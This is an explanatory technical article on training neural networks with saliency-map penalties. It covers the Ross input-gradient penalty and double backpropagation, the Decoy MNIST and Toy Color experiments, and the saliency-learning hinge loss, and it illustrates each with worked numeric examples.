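# Training neural networks with saliency masks: the Ross input-gradient penalty and its successors

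## Saliency maps and how a training loss can include them

A saliency map gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for how strongly it affects a neural network's output. Researchers first used these maps to inspect trained networks. Later methods also use them during training, by adding a term that depends on the map to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) shrinks the scores of parts of the input that annotators marked as irrelevant. *Saliency Learning* (Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues, 2019) penalises negative scores on words marked as evidence for the label. Both methods need these marks, supplied as a mask over the input. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) hides the lowest-scoring parts of the input and trains the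 network to give the same output without them, which requires no human annotation.

The main reason to include saliency maps in a training loss is to keep the network from relying on shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training data but not in the conditions that matter. In the best-known case, roughly one fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, a standard image-recognition dataset, carry a watermark in the lower left corner, according to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). The organisers had collected the pictures automatically from Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither they nor the contestants noticed the marks for many years. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) drew a heat map for a classifier built on Fisher vectors, an image encoding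 that predates deep learning, and found that the watermark was its most important feature. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when they edited the watermark out, and it labelled a picture of a sports car in a meadow as a horse when they pasted the watermark onto it. A deep network that they examined for comparison responded to the animals themselves.

Test accuracy could not have exposed this, because the test photographs had the same watermarks. A heat map could expose it, in principle from a single image, but the heat map did not change the classifier. Ross and colleagues complain that explanation tools "cannot correct the problems they reveal", and Ghaeini and colleagues say so in nearly the same words.

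Andrew Ross's master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), gives a medical example of what can happen when developers have no way to correct a model. A rule-based system trained on hospital records learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care and the treatment worked. Developers could spot the problem because they could read the system's rules, and they responded by avoiding the more accurate neural network altogether. Ross points out that the records still held plenty of useful information, and asks how a model might use it despite the flaw.

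Saliency maps do not always reveal a shortcut. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) notes that networks may use features that people cannot notice, and that some maps change under tiny perturbations of the input.

### The input gradient

The simplest saliency map comes from the input gradient, the derivative of a network's output with respect to each input feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivated it with a linear model, where a class score is w·x + b and the size of each weight in w shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score at that image. Backpropagation, the procedure used to obtain gradients for training, computes all of these derivatives in a single pass if it continues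 past the first layer to the input. The paper then took their absolute values and kept the largest across the three colour channels, which left one score per pixel. Many other procedures also assign importance scores to input features, and they are collectively called attribution methods.

For example, suppose a model with three features predicts label 1 with probability p = sigmoid(w·x), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Feature 1 is a shortcut, feature 2 is the true evidence and feature 3 is background. If the input is x = (1, 1, 1), the weights are w = (2, −1, 0.5) and the true label is 1, then w·x = 1.5 and p = 0.818. The model gets this example right with some confidence, but it does so because of the shortcut. The true evidence has a negative weight, so it lowers p.

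The derivative of p with respect to feature i is p(1 − p)·w_i, and p(1 − p) is 0.149 here. For each feature, the table gives the resulting gradient and the model's output probability when that feature alone drops from 1 to 0.

| Feature | Weight | Gradient of p | Gradient of log p | p with the feature at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, shortcut | 2 | 0.298 | 0.365 | 0.378 |
| 2, true evidence | −1 | −0.149 | −0.182 | 0.924 |
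| 3, background | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.091 | 0.731 |

The sign matters because a map of absolute values would correctly show feature 2 as the second most important feature but hide that it pushes the output in the wrong direction.

Which output one differentiates also matters a good deal for a training penalty, though hardly for a picture. The gradient of the raw score w·x is (2, −1, 0.5), and the gradients of p and log p are smaller multiples of it, so all three rank the features identically. But if every weight doubles, the model relies on the shortcut twice as heavily and p rises to 0.953, while the gradient of p on feature 1 falls from 0.298 to 0.181, because the sigmoid flattens as the model grows more confident. A penalty on that gradient would therefore fall even though the model had become more dependent on the shortcut. Ross and colleagues describe the same effect, warning that input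 gradients can be uninformatively small far from the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. They also observe that gradients of log probabilities stay more even across a region than gradients of probabilities.

### Differentiating twice

To train on a map, one adds an explanation loss, a term that depends on the saliency map, to the ordinary task loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

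The number λ sets how much the map matters relative to getting the label right. In the two methods that use human marks, the explanation loss also depends on an annotation mask, an array of zeros and ones. A 1 marks an irrelevant feature in the mask of Ross and colleagues, but a word that is evidence for the label in the mask of Ghaeini and colleagues. In the three-feature model, an annotator would put a 1 on the shortcut (and perhaps the background) for the first method, and on feature 2 alone for the second.

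Both of these explanation losses contain an input gradient, so training by gradient descent requires differentiating that gradient with respect to the weights. Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun worked out how to do this in 1992 and called it double backpropagation. Their penalty used no mask and was the squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the whole input. They wanted to improve generalisation, not explanations, by making the error less sensitive to small changes in the input. Ross shows in his thesis that using a mask of all ones with the log probability of the predicted class essentially recovers their method.

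The network first computes an output from the input. A first backward pass then computes the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and the software records the operations in this pass so that they can be differentiated too (in PyTorch, the option is `create_graph=True`). The penalty is computed from this gradient and added to the task loss, and a second backward pass differentiates the sum with respect to the weights. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, describes this as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth, whose second half is the first backward pass. The procedure never builds the full matrix of second derivatives, which would be too large to be practical.

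The penalty makes training slower. Etmann counts the linear operations, such as matrix products and convolutions, that make up most of the computation. A network with L layers needs 2L − 1 of them for a normal training step, 4L − 1 when the penalty uses the gradient of the training loss itself, and generally 5L − 2 when it uses the gradient of some other quantity. For ten layers, the counts are 19, 39 and 48, so a step with the penalty takes roughly two to two and a half times as many of these operations.

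Training can also reduce the penalty in networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z). Such a network is piecewise linear, so a small change to the input leaves the input gradient unchanged as long as no unit switches on or off. But the input gradient still depends on the weights. If it didn't, the penalty's derivative with respect to the weights would be zero and training could not reduce it.

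One unit shows why that does not happen. Let f(x) = v·max(0, ux + b) with u = 2, v = 3 and b = −1, at x = 1. The unit is on, since ux + b = 1, and the input gradient is v·u = 6. Changing x to 1.1 leaves the gradient at 6, but changing u to 2.1 raises it to 6.3. The squared gradient is (vu)² = 36, with derivative 2v²u = 36 with respect to u and 2vu² = 24 with respect to v, so gradient descent can shrink it by reducing u and v. The derivative with respect to b is zero, because b affects the input gradient only by helping determine whether the unit is on.

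The same holds at any depth. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, derive the weight updates for a ReLU network when the loss penalises the gradient along a chosen direction at some layer. The input-gradient penalty is the case where that layer is the input. The gradient is a product of weight matrices and on/off gates, and the gates have a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Each weight matrix therefore gets the usual update, a backward signal times a forward signal, except that the forward signal is the penalised direction instead of the data, and the update is scaled by the size of the current gradient.

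That result applies to raw scores. If the network ends in a sigmoid or softmax, the gradient of the probability varies with the input even where no unit switches on or off, as p(1 − p) does in the three-feature model. The biases also receive some training signal, because p depends on them.

The input gradient of a ReLU network can jump. In the one-unit example, it drops from 6 to 0 as x falls past 0.5 and the unit turns off, so the penalty jumps too. Etmann argues that this is tolerable in practice because training averages the penalty over a batch of examples whose jumps occur in different places, and the average is much smoother than any single term.

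### Three questions about a trained network

Once a saliency map is part of the loss, it is easy to make the map look right, so three questions that people tend to confuse need separate answers. Does the map agree with what humans marked? Does it reflect what the network uses? Does the network do better when a misleading cue disappears or changes? Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the usual names for the first two. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which for a saliency map usually means how well it agrees with an annotation mask. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. The third question is about behaviour, and answering it requires a changed test set but no map.

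Jacovi and Goldberg say that tests of faithfulness must not rely on human judgement or human labels. People who could see whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This rule matters for training with masks because, if the loss rewards a network for agreeing with the mask, high agreement after training mostly shows that the optimiser reduced the loss.

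Tests of faithfulness usually delete parts of the input. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability when the highest-scored features are removed, and a large fall suggests that the map is faithful. Sufficiency is the fall when only those features are kept, so a smaller fall is better. Neither measure is conclusive. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, deletion tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is rarely true of a deep network. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem", since different tests make different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

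Plausibility and faithfulness can disagree even in the three-feature model, which is simple enough for the independence assumption to hold exactly for its raw score. The input gradient ranks the shortcut, feature 1, highest. Removing feature 1 lowers p from 0.818 to 0.378, a comprehensiveness of 0.440, and keeping only feature 1 raises p to 0.881, a sufficiency of −0.063. This map is faithful, but an annotator who marked feature 2 would call it wrong. A map that copies the annotator's mask and highlights feature 2 is perfectly plausible, but both tests rate it as unfaithful. Removing feature 2 raises p to 0.924, a comprehensiveness of −0.107, and keeping only feature 2 lowers p to 0.269, a sufficiency of 0.549. The model behaves the same whichever map is used. On test data without the shortcut, it gives this example a probability of 0.378 and gets the label wrong.

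The methods of Ross and Ghaeini change a network's weights rather than editing its saliency map. Ross and colleagues argue that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining the explanations should also constrain the behaviour. They describe input gradients as "necessarily faithful to the model". This is true by definition for very small changes to the input, but it can fail for large ones, such as removing a whole cue. Suppose a network responds to a shortcut x through the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x). At x = 1 the ReLU unit is off and the input gradient is exactly zero, so a penalty on that gradient is already satisfied and doesn't change the weights. Yet removing the shortcut by setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

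## Ross et al. (2017): shrinking gradients in regions marked irrelevant

Ross and colleagues add a single term to the usual loss for training a classifier. Suppose there are N training examples with D features each, and K classes. For example n, the network outputs a probability p_nk for class k, and the label y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The annotation mask A has one entry for each feature of each example, with A_nd = 1 where feature d should be irrelevant to the label of example n. The full loss is

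L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The last term is weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters θ small. The middle term, without its weight λ₁, is the Ross penalty. For every feature with a 1 in the mask, the penalty takes the derivative of the summed log probabilities with respect to that feature and squares it. The loss therefore rises if a small change in a supposedly irrelevant feature would change the prediction. Later papers often call the whole method RRR or R3.

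An example whose mask is all zeros adds nothing to the penalty, so annotators don't have to mark the whole dataset. Ross and colleagues prefer a mask that can differ between examples to a single list of irrelevant features, because many features matter only in the context of particular examples. They suggest weighted marks as an extension, and *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) defines a mask that can take any value between 0 and 1.

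### Why the penalty targets irrelevant features

Ross and colleagues penalized large gradients on irrelevant features rather than rewarding large gradients on relevant ones. They had two reasons. A good network should often have small gradients even on relevant features, because its output hardly changes far from the decision boundary. Also, nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be.

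Suppose the three-feature model relied only on feature 2, the true evidence. With a weight of 1, p would be 0.731 and its gradient with respect to that feature would be 0.197. With a weight of 5, p would rise to 0.993, but the gradient would fall to 0.033. A loss that rewarded large probability gradients would therefore favour the first model, even though it gives the right answer a lower probability. This problem does not arise for irrelevant features, because their gradients should be zero.

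The drawback is that the penalty discourages the network from using marked features without directing it towards the right ones. If the data contain two shortcuts and the annotators mark only one, the network can switch to the other.

Developers could also delete the marked features or forbid the network from using them. Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty because human marks may be imprecise, and a softly penalized network can still use a wrongly marked feature if it helps enough in predicting the labels. Another option is to replace the marked features with other values and train the network to give the same output, but unlike a gradient penalty, this requires someone to decide what counts as a sensible replacement in each domain.

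The Ross penalty requires a shortcut that someone can point to in the input. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) lists this as a common requirement of this and related methods. A watermark meets the requirement, but the overall brightness of a photograph does not, because a mask for it would have to cover every pixel.

### What the penalty measures

The penalty contains the sum of the log probabilities of all classes, including the wrong ones. Expanding that sum shows what the penalty responds to. A softmax network computes a raw score, or logit, z_k for each class and converts it to a probability, with

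log p_k = z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of this with respect to feature d is ∂z_k/∂x_d − Σ_j p_j ∂z_j/∂x_d. The second part is the same for every class, so it appears K times in the sum, and

∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k = Σ_k (1 − K p_k) ∂z_k/∂x_d

The penalised gradient is thus a weighted sum of the logit gradients, and the weights depend on how confident the network is. In a ten-class problem, if the network is almost certain of one class, that class's logit gradient has a weight of about −9 and each of the others has a weight of about 1. If the network gives every class a probability of 0.1, all ten weights are zero.

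With two classes, the expression reduces to (1 − 2p) ∂z/∂x_d, where p is the probability of label 1 and z is the difference between the two logits. In the three-feature model, z is w·x. If the annotator marks only the shortcut, A = (1, 0, 0). At x = (1, 1, 1), p is 0.818 and the shortcut's weight is 2, so the penalised gradient is (1 − 1.635) × 2 = −1.27. The penalty before multiplication by λ₁ is the square of this gradient, 1.61.

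Summing over classes avoids the earlier problem, in which doubling every weight in the model lowered the gradient of p on the shortcut. Doubling the weights also lowers the gradient of log p, from 0.365 to 0.190, but it raises the Ross penalty from 1.61 to 13.1. This happens because 1 − 2p approaches −1 as p approaches 1, so the penalty approaches the squared logit gradient. Ross and colleagues give a more practical reason, that the sum was slightly more stable than the log probability of the predicted class alone, perhaps because the predicted class switches abruptly at the decision boundary, though the two performed comparably.

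But the penalty is also zero at p = 0.5, however heavily the logit depends on the shortcut. If p fell from 0.818 to 0.6 while the shortcut kept its weight of 2, the penalty would drop from 1.61 to 0.16. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the network less confident.

This also affects the wrong weights. In the three-feature model, the penalty's derivative is 3.13 with respect to the shortcut's weight and 1.52 with respect to the weight of the true evidence, while the cross-entropy's derivative is −0.18 with respect to each. With λ₁ = 1, gradient descent on this one example lowers the shortcut's weight, as intended, but it also makes the weight of the true evidence more negative, because that brings p closer to 0.5. This side effect is proportional to the square of the shortcut's weight, so it fades as that weight shrinks. A model that does not use the shortcut has zero penalty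 at any level of confidence, so good solutions still have the lowest loss, although this does not guarantee that training reaches them.

Ross and colleagues give nearly this interpretation on the last slide of their conference talk. The summed log probability is −K times the cross-entropy between the prediction and a uniformly random guess, which they label "distance from total uncertainty". That distance is at its minimum when all classes are equally likely, so its gradient is zero there. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, call a penalty on this gradient "certainty sensitivity".

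They also give some evidence that gradient penalties lower confidence. Their networks trained with a penalty on every pixel tended to assign higher probabilities to the classes they did not predict than other networks did. Those networks were trained with double backpropagation rather than the Ross penalty's sum over classes, so the result is only indirect evidence that the Ross penalty lowers confidence.

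A penalty on the logit gradient would not have this weakness. In the three-feature model, it would be 4 at any confidence. But researchers have not settled on which output to differentiate. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examines a descendant of the method that penalises gradients at a hidden layer, and treats the choice between logits and summed log probabilities as a setting to tune.

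### Setting the penalty weight

Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on validation data. That can fail here because validation data normally come from the same source as the training data and contain the same shortcut. A network that relies on the shortcut will score well on them, so the procedure may select a penalty too weak to have any effect.

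Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the weighted penalty are roughly equal. In their tests, accuracy on shortcut-free data was highest when the two terms were similar at the start of training, and a λ₁ off by a factor of ten made little difference. The rule can be applied without shortcut-free data, although they needed such data to check it.

In the three-feature model, the cross-entropy is 0.201 and the penalty is 1.61, so the rule gives a λ₁ of about 0.125. At that value, gradient descent lowers the shortcut's weight and leaves the weight of the true evidence almost unchanged, because the cross-entropy now offsets the side effect.

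Most of the experiments used λ₁ = 1000. This value is of little use in other settings because it depends on the units of the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same network function has gradients 255 times smaller and a penalty about 65,000 times smaller.

If λ₁ is far too large, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the network does no better than random guessing. This fits the derivation, since the penalty is zero for a network that gives all classes equal probability. In his thesis, Ross describes another failure on a two-dimensional problem with a penalty on both features. When the penalty was much larger than the cross-entropy, training set the gradients to zero in some regions, usually near the edges of the data.

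### Three datasets with a known shortcut

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on datasets they built so that more than one rule would fit the training labels. All the experiments used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU units.

#### Toy Color

Toy Color consists of 5 × 5 pixel images in four colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels share one colour and the three middle pixels of the top row have three different colours. In class 2, neither condition holds. A network can therefore classify the images perfectly with either rule. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule from every random starting point. When the mask marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule.

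The switch took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every minibatch (the small group of examples used for one training step) included annotated ones. This guarantee matters because a random minibatch of 256 from a dataset of about 20,000 images, the size implied by the 5% figure, would contain on average only 0.64 of the 50 annotated images, and about half of all training steps would have no penalty. The change from one rule to the other was gradual, and the network used a mixture of both over a wide range of settings.

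Ross and colleagues judged which rule a network had learned by counting how many of its largest gradients fell in the corners and how many in the top row. The loss directly suppresses gradients in the corners, so their absence there is weak evidence that the network switched rules. The large gradients that reappeared in the top row, where the other valid rule applies, are stronger evidence. Images that satisfy one rule and violate the other would have tested the network's behaviour directly.

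Masks also reduced the amount of data needed. The network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy without a mask, but fewer than 100 with a mask over everything except the corners. That mask nearly reveals the rule, since it marks 21 of the 25 pixels as irrelevant. Masking only the top-row pixels, or everything except them, also helped.

Marking only the corners had the opposite effect, reducing accuracy until the dataset was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn because three pixels can differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four. If so, a correct mask can reduce a network's accuracy when the remaining evidence is hard to learn and data are scarce.

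#### Iris-Cancer

Iris-Cancer combines two well-known datasets. Each of its 100 rows pairs four measurements of an iris flower with 30 measurements from a breast tumour, matched so that the flower's species and the tumour's diagnosis give the same label. The flower measurements serve as the shortcut.

An ordinary network reached 92% test accuracy, averaged over 350 random splits of the data. When Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements from the test set, accuracy fell to 81%. Networks trained with a mask over the flower measurements had nearly identical accuracy whether or not the test set included those measurements. The dataset is tiny, with only about 33 rows in each test set, but the many splits make the average fairly reliable.

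#### Decoy MNIST

Decoy MNIST adds a 4 × 4 pixel grey square to a randomly chosen corner of each MNIST image of a handwritten digit. In the training set, the shade of the square is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 0 gets a white square and a 9 gets a dark grey one. In the test set, the shade is random.

On the original MNIST images, the network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% in testing. On Decoy MNIST, it reached 99.6% in training but only 55% in testing. When the mask marked the 16 pixels of the square in each training image, test accuracy returned to the level of the same network on the original MNIST.

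This is the most convincing result in the paper because it measures the network's behaviour without relying on a saliency map. A network that had only flattened its gradients around the square but kept using the shade would still have failed on the test set. The result also shows that the network learned the digits despite the loss of confidence described above.

The shortcut was unusually easy to mark, however, because it occupied about 2% of each image, never meaningfully overlapped the digit, and was in a location the experimenters knew exactly. The network also had plenty of other evidence to use, since it got more than half of the test images right even with a misleading square.

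Many later papers report results on Decoy MNIST, but not all use the same data. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts a square in all four corners, and *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) places a coloured decoy next to the digit and randomly swaps their positions. Scores on these two versions are not comparable with the original 55%.

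### Find-another-explanation

The penalty needs a mask, and sometimes nobody knows what to mark. For such cases, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure that builds masks from the networks themselves:

1. Train a first network without a mask.
2. Compute its input gradients on the whole training set. Set the mask to 1 wherever a gradient is at least a fraction c of the largest one. The authors often used c = 0.67, which marked 2–5% of the entries.
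3. Train a second network with this mask, so that it pays a penalty for relying on the features that mattered most to the first.
4. Add the second network's largest gradients to the mask, train a third network, and continue until accuracy falls or the maps stop changing.

This produces several networks that fit the data for different reasons, and a domain expert can then choose among them. In their talk, Ross and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves. Training easily finds a network that detects snow in the background, while a network that compares the animals' faces is harder to find. Penalising the first solution should lead training to the others.

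On Toy Color, the first network used the corner rule and the second used the top-row rule. The third, with both rules penalised, produced noisy maps and performed no better than chance. This supports the earlier claim that the penalty changes which rule a network uses. If the second network had still relied on the corners in a way that its gradients didn't show, the third could presumably have done the same and kept its accuracy. The support is limited because the authors had raised λ₁ to a million for the third network, and they warn that the size of the penalty may partly explain its low accuracy.

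On Decoy MNIST, one round of the procedure recovered the accuracy of the original MNIST. On Iris-Cancer, the first network had high training accuracy but low accuracy on the test set without flower measurements. Training accuracy fell in later networks, while test accuracy rose. In both cases, the procedure removed the shortcut without annotations marking its location.

It worked because the shortcut was what the first network relied on most. The procedure cannot distinguish a shortcut from real evidence, so it would penalise the real evidence if a network learned that first. Something like this happened on Decoy MNIST, where some networks in the last round went back to using the grey squares. Someone also still has to pick the right network from the set. Ross and colleagues could tell which was best because they had test data with the shortcut broken, which a developer facing an unknown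 shortcut would not have.

Results on text were less clear. On posts from an atheism newsgroup and a Christianity newsgroup, the words that mattered most changed from round to round and mostly remained plausible. Training accuracy usually stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

The procedure can also miss solutions. In his thesis, Ross gives an example with two features, where one class has positive values of both and the other has negative values of both. Either feature alone separates the classes perfectly, but the first network tends to learn a diagonal boundary that uses both. Both features then have large gradients everywhere, so the mask fills up after one round and the second network's penalty applies to everything. In the thesis, Ross also weakens the paper's claim that the procedure has covered the space of possible models when accuracy falls or the maps stop changing, writing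 only that it "may have".

His remedy is to train the networks at the same time and penalise each pair for having similar gradients. If v and w are the input gradients of two networks at the same example, the added term is

(v·w)² / ((v·v)(w·w) + 10⁻⁶)

This is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, with a small constant to prevent division by zero. It is zero when they are at right angles and close to 1 when they point in the same or opposite directions. On the two-feature problem, a pair of networks trained this way learned two boundaries at right angles, which the sequential procedure had not found.

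### How good are the maps?

The accuracy results depend on changed test sets, not on inspecting the maps. The paper also makes claims about the maps, mainly by comparing input gradients with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients are the importance scores.

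On the newsgroup posts, Ross and colleagues found that gradients picked out all the words that LIME did, with similar weights, plus others that LIME left out. On Toy Color, both methods highlighted the corners. On Decoy MNIST, both showed that the grey square had led the network to classify a 7 as a 3, though LIME showed more clearly how much the digit itself mattered. The paper gives example maps for these comparisons but no score for how closely the methods agree across a dataset.

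Some agreement between LIME and input gradients is expected mathematically. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) studied a simplified version of LIME for continuous data, which adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a linear model without weighting the samples. They proved that, with enough samples, its scores equal the average input gradient over the same noisy inputs. If the noise is small and the network is roughly linear nearby, that average is close to the gradient at the input itself. Agreement then shows little more than that the network is locally smooth. LIME for text and images removes whole words or patches, which is a much larger change, so agreement on the newsgroup posts is more informative.

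LIME and the input gradients disagreed on Iris-Cancer. LIME found only one important feature, a tumour measurement, while the gradients were large for the flower measurements. Accuracy dropped by 11 points without the flower measurements, so the network must have relied on them, and the gradients were more accurate here.

Later measurements found less agreement between explanation methods than the paper's examples suggest. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared LIME with another perturbation method and four gradient-based methods. For a classifier of news articles, LIME's word rankings had a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.6 with those of the other methods. Among the 11 highest-scored words, two methods usually put fewer than a tenth in the same position. The methods also tended to disagree more for neural networks than for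 logistic regression, and for data with more features. The close match that Ross and colleagues saw may therefore be partly due to their small networks and hand-picked examples.

Input gradients can also be unreliable when the position of the evidence varies. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* studies images in which a digit and an uninformative patch appear one above the other in random order. For a simplified version of this dataset, it proves that the input gradients of an ordinary network with one hidden layer do not single out the part of each image that holds the evidence. The grey squares of Decoy MNIST also move from image to image, so a gradient map of a single image may not reliably show what the network used in that image.

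The advantage in speed is much clearer. These are the average times that Ross and colleagues measured for explaining one prediction on a laptop:

| Dataset | Features | LIME | Input gradient | LIME time ÷ gradient time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris-Cancer | 34 | 0.03 s | 0.000019 s | about 1,600 |
| Toy Color | 75 | 1.03 s | 0.000013 s | about 79,000 |
| Decoy MNIST | 784 | 1.54 s | 0.000045 s | about 34,000 |
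| Newsgroup posts | 5,000 | 2.59 s | 0.000520 s | about 5,000 |

Ross et al. caution that these times are only rough, since each dataset used a different version of LIME and they had not optimised the gradient code. Even so, only gradients are fast enough to use in a training loss. At these speeds, one pass over the 60,000 MNIST training images would take nearly 26 hours with LIME and less than three seconds with gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the second differentiation made training steps slightly more than twice as long, in line with Etmann's count.

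All the comparisons with LIME use networks trained without a mask. LIME maps would have been most useful for the networks trained with the penalty, as a check not directly influenced by the loss.

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients become uninformative far from the decision boundary. They add that gradients can be hard to interpret when individual features mean nothing to a person, as with pixels or the components of a word vector, and that masks are hard to specify for the same reason.

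This last difficulty did not arise in the experiments. Ross et al. had put the shortcuts into Iris-Cancer and Decoy MNIST themselves, so they could generate exact masks for every example without extra effort. They did not collect any marks from annotators, although the possibility of imprecise marks was one of their reasons for choosing a soft penalty. They also did not use an annotation mask on the newsgroup posts, the one dataset without a planted shortcut, where someone would have had to judge which words should be irrelevant.

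Ross et al. (2017) did not test whether the saliency maps help people. Ross and Doshi-Velez later ran a pilot study, but they asked its 11 participants to identify digits in images altered to fool a network, not to judge saliency maps.

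## Ghaeini et al. (2019): penalising negative gradients on words marked as evidence

Saliency learning, the method of Ghaeini and colleagues, increases the loss whenever a word marked as evidence has a negative gradient. The Ross penalty, by contrast, only discourages the model from relying on the wrong features.

Suppose a text has n words and the network represents each word by a vector of d numbers, called its embedding. The loss for one example is

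C = L + λ Σ_i max(0, −Z_i Σ_j ∂f/∂X_ij)

Here L is the ordinary task loss, f is the network's output for the correct label, and X_ij is the j-th number in the embedding of word i. Z is the annotation mask, which is 1 for each word marked as evidence. The inner sum adds the gradients across a word's d embedding dimensions to give one signed score. A marked word with a score of 0.2 adds nothing to the loss, while one with a score of −0.2 adds 0.2λ. This kind of function, flat on one side of a threshold and rising in a straight line on the other, is called a hinge loss.

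Unmarked words, including every word in a negative example such as a sentence that reports no event, have a Z_i of zero and so add nothing to the penalty, whatever their gradients. Ghaeini and colleagues mark only positive evidence because people find it more natural to specify. A person can point to the word that reports an attack, but usually no particular word shows that a sentence reports no event. As with the Ross penalty, unannotated examples can have a mask of zeros.

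### How it differs from the Ross penalty

Besides the new formula, Ghaeini and colleagues name three differences from Ross and colleagues' method. They apply the penalty to intermediate layers as well as the input, annotate whole words rather than single input dimensions, and use correct annotations, whereas they say Ross and colleagues used random ones to find different decision boundaries.

The difference in layers is real, but the difference in annotation matters only when a word is represented by many dimensions. In Ross and colleagues' newsgroup experiment, each input feature was a weighted count of one word, so a mask over dimensions would have been a mask over words. The third description is inaccurate because the find-another-explanation masks came from earlier networks' gradients and the Decoy MNIST masks came from a known shortcut.

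The change in the formula matters more than any of these. Ross and colleagues had left it to future work to specify whether a feature should count for or against a class, and the hinge loss is a simple way to do that.

### What the hinge loss leaves unchanged

In the three-feature model, Z = (0, 1, 0) marks the second feature, which is the true evidence. Its gradient is −0.149, so the penalty is 0.149. The penalty is zero once that feature's weight is no longer negative.

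Suppose training raises that weight from −1 to 0.1 and leaves the shortcut's weight at 2. The penalty is now zero and p is 0.931. Removing the true evidence lowers p only to 0.924, while removing the shortcut lowers it to 0.646. The model still relies mostly on the shortcut, and saliency learning has no further effect on it. With a mask on the shortcut, the Ross penalty would be 2.97.

The penalty can also shrink while the marked weight stays negative. If that weight remains at −1 and the shortcut's weight rises from 2 to 5, the sigmoid flattens and the penalty falls from 0.149 to 0.011. At the starting weights, the penalty's derivative is −0.244 with respect to the marked weight and −0.095 with respect to the shortcut's weight, so a gradient descent step raises both. The shortcut's weight affects the penalty because the gradient is taken of the probability. A hinge on the gradient of the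 raw score w·x would depend on the marked weight alone.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models*, propose an order loss that divides the size of each marked word's gradient by the largest gradient on any unmarked word, and squares the shortfall if the ratio is below 1. For the original three-feature model, the ratio is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. When the marked weight is 0.1, the ratio drops to 0.05 and the loss rises to 0.90, so the order loss penalises the reliance on the shortcut, which the hinge does not. But it ignores signs, so a weight of −2 on the true evidence would reduce the loss to zero.

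### The sign of a word's gradient

In the three-feature model, each feature is a single number, and a positive gradient means that the feature supports the label. For a word embedding, the sum of the gradients measures how the output changes if every number in the embedding rises by the same small amount. Removing or replacing a word does not change the embedding in this way, so a positive sum does not clearly mean that the word supports the label.

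A word with the embedding (−1, 0.5) and the gradient (0.4, −0.1) has a hinge loss of zero, because the gradient's components sum to 0.3. Yet setting the embedding to zero would raise the output by about 0.45, so the word counts against the label. If we reverse the sign of the first embedding dimension and of the network weights applied to it, the network computes the same function, but the word's gradient becomes (−0.4, −0.1) and the hinge loss becomes 0.5. The hinge loss therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

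*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) lists other ways to reduce a gradient vector to one score: the mean, two measures of the vector's length, and gradient × input. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds the products. Changing the sign of a dimension does not affect it, so it gives −0.45 in both versions of the example. The measures of length are never negative, so a hinge loss would have nothing to penalise.

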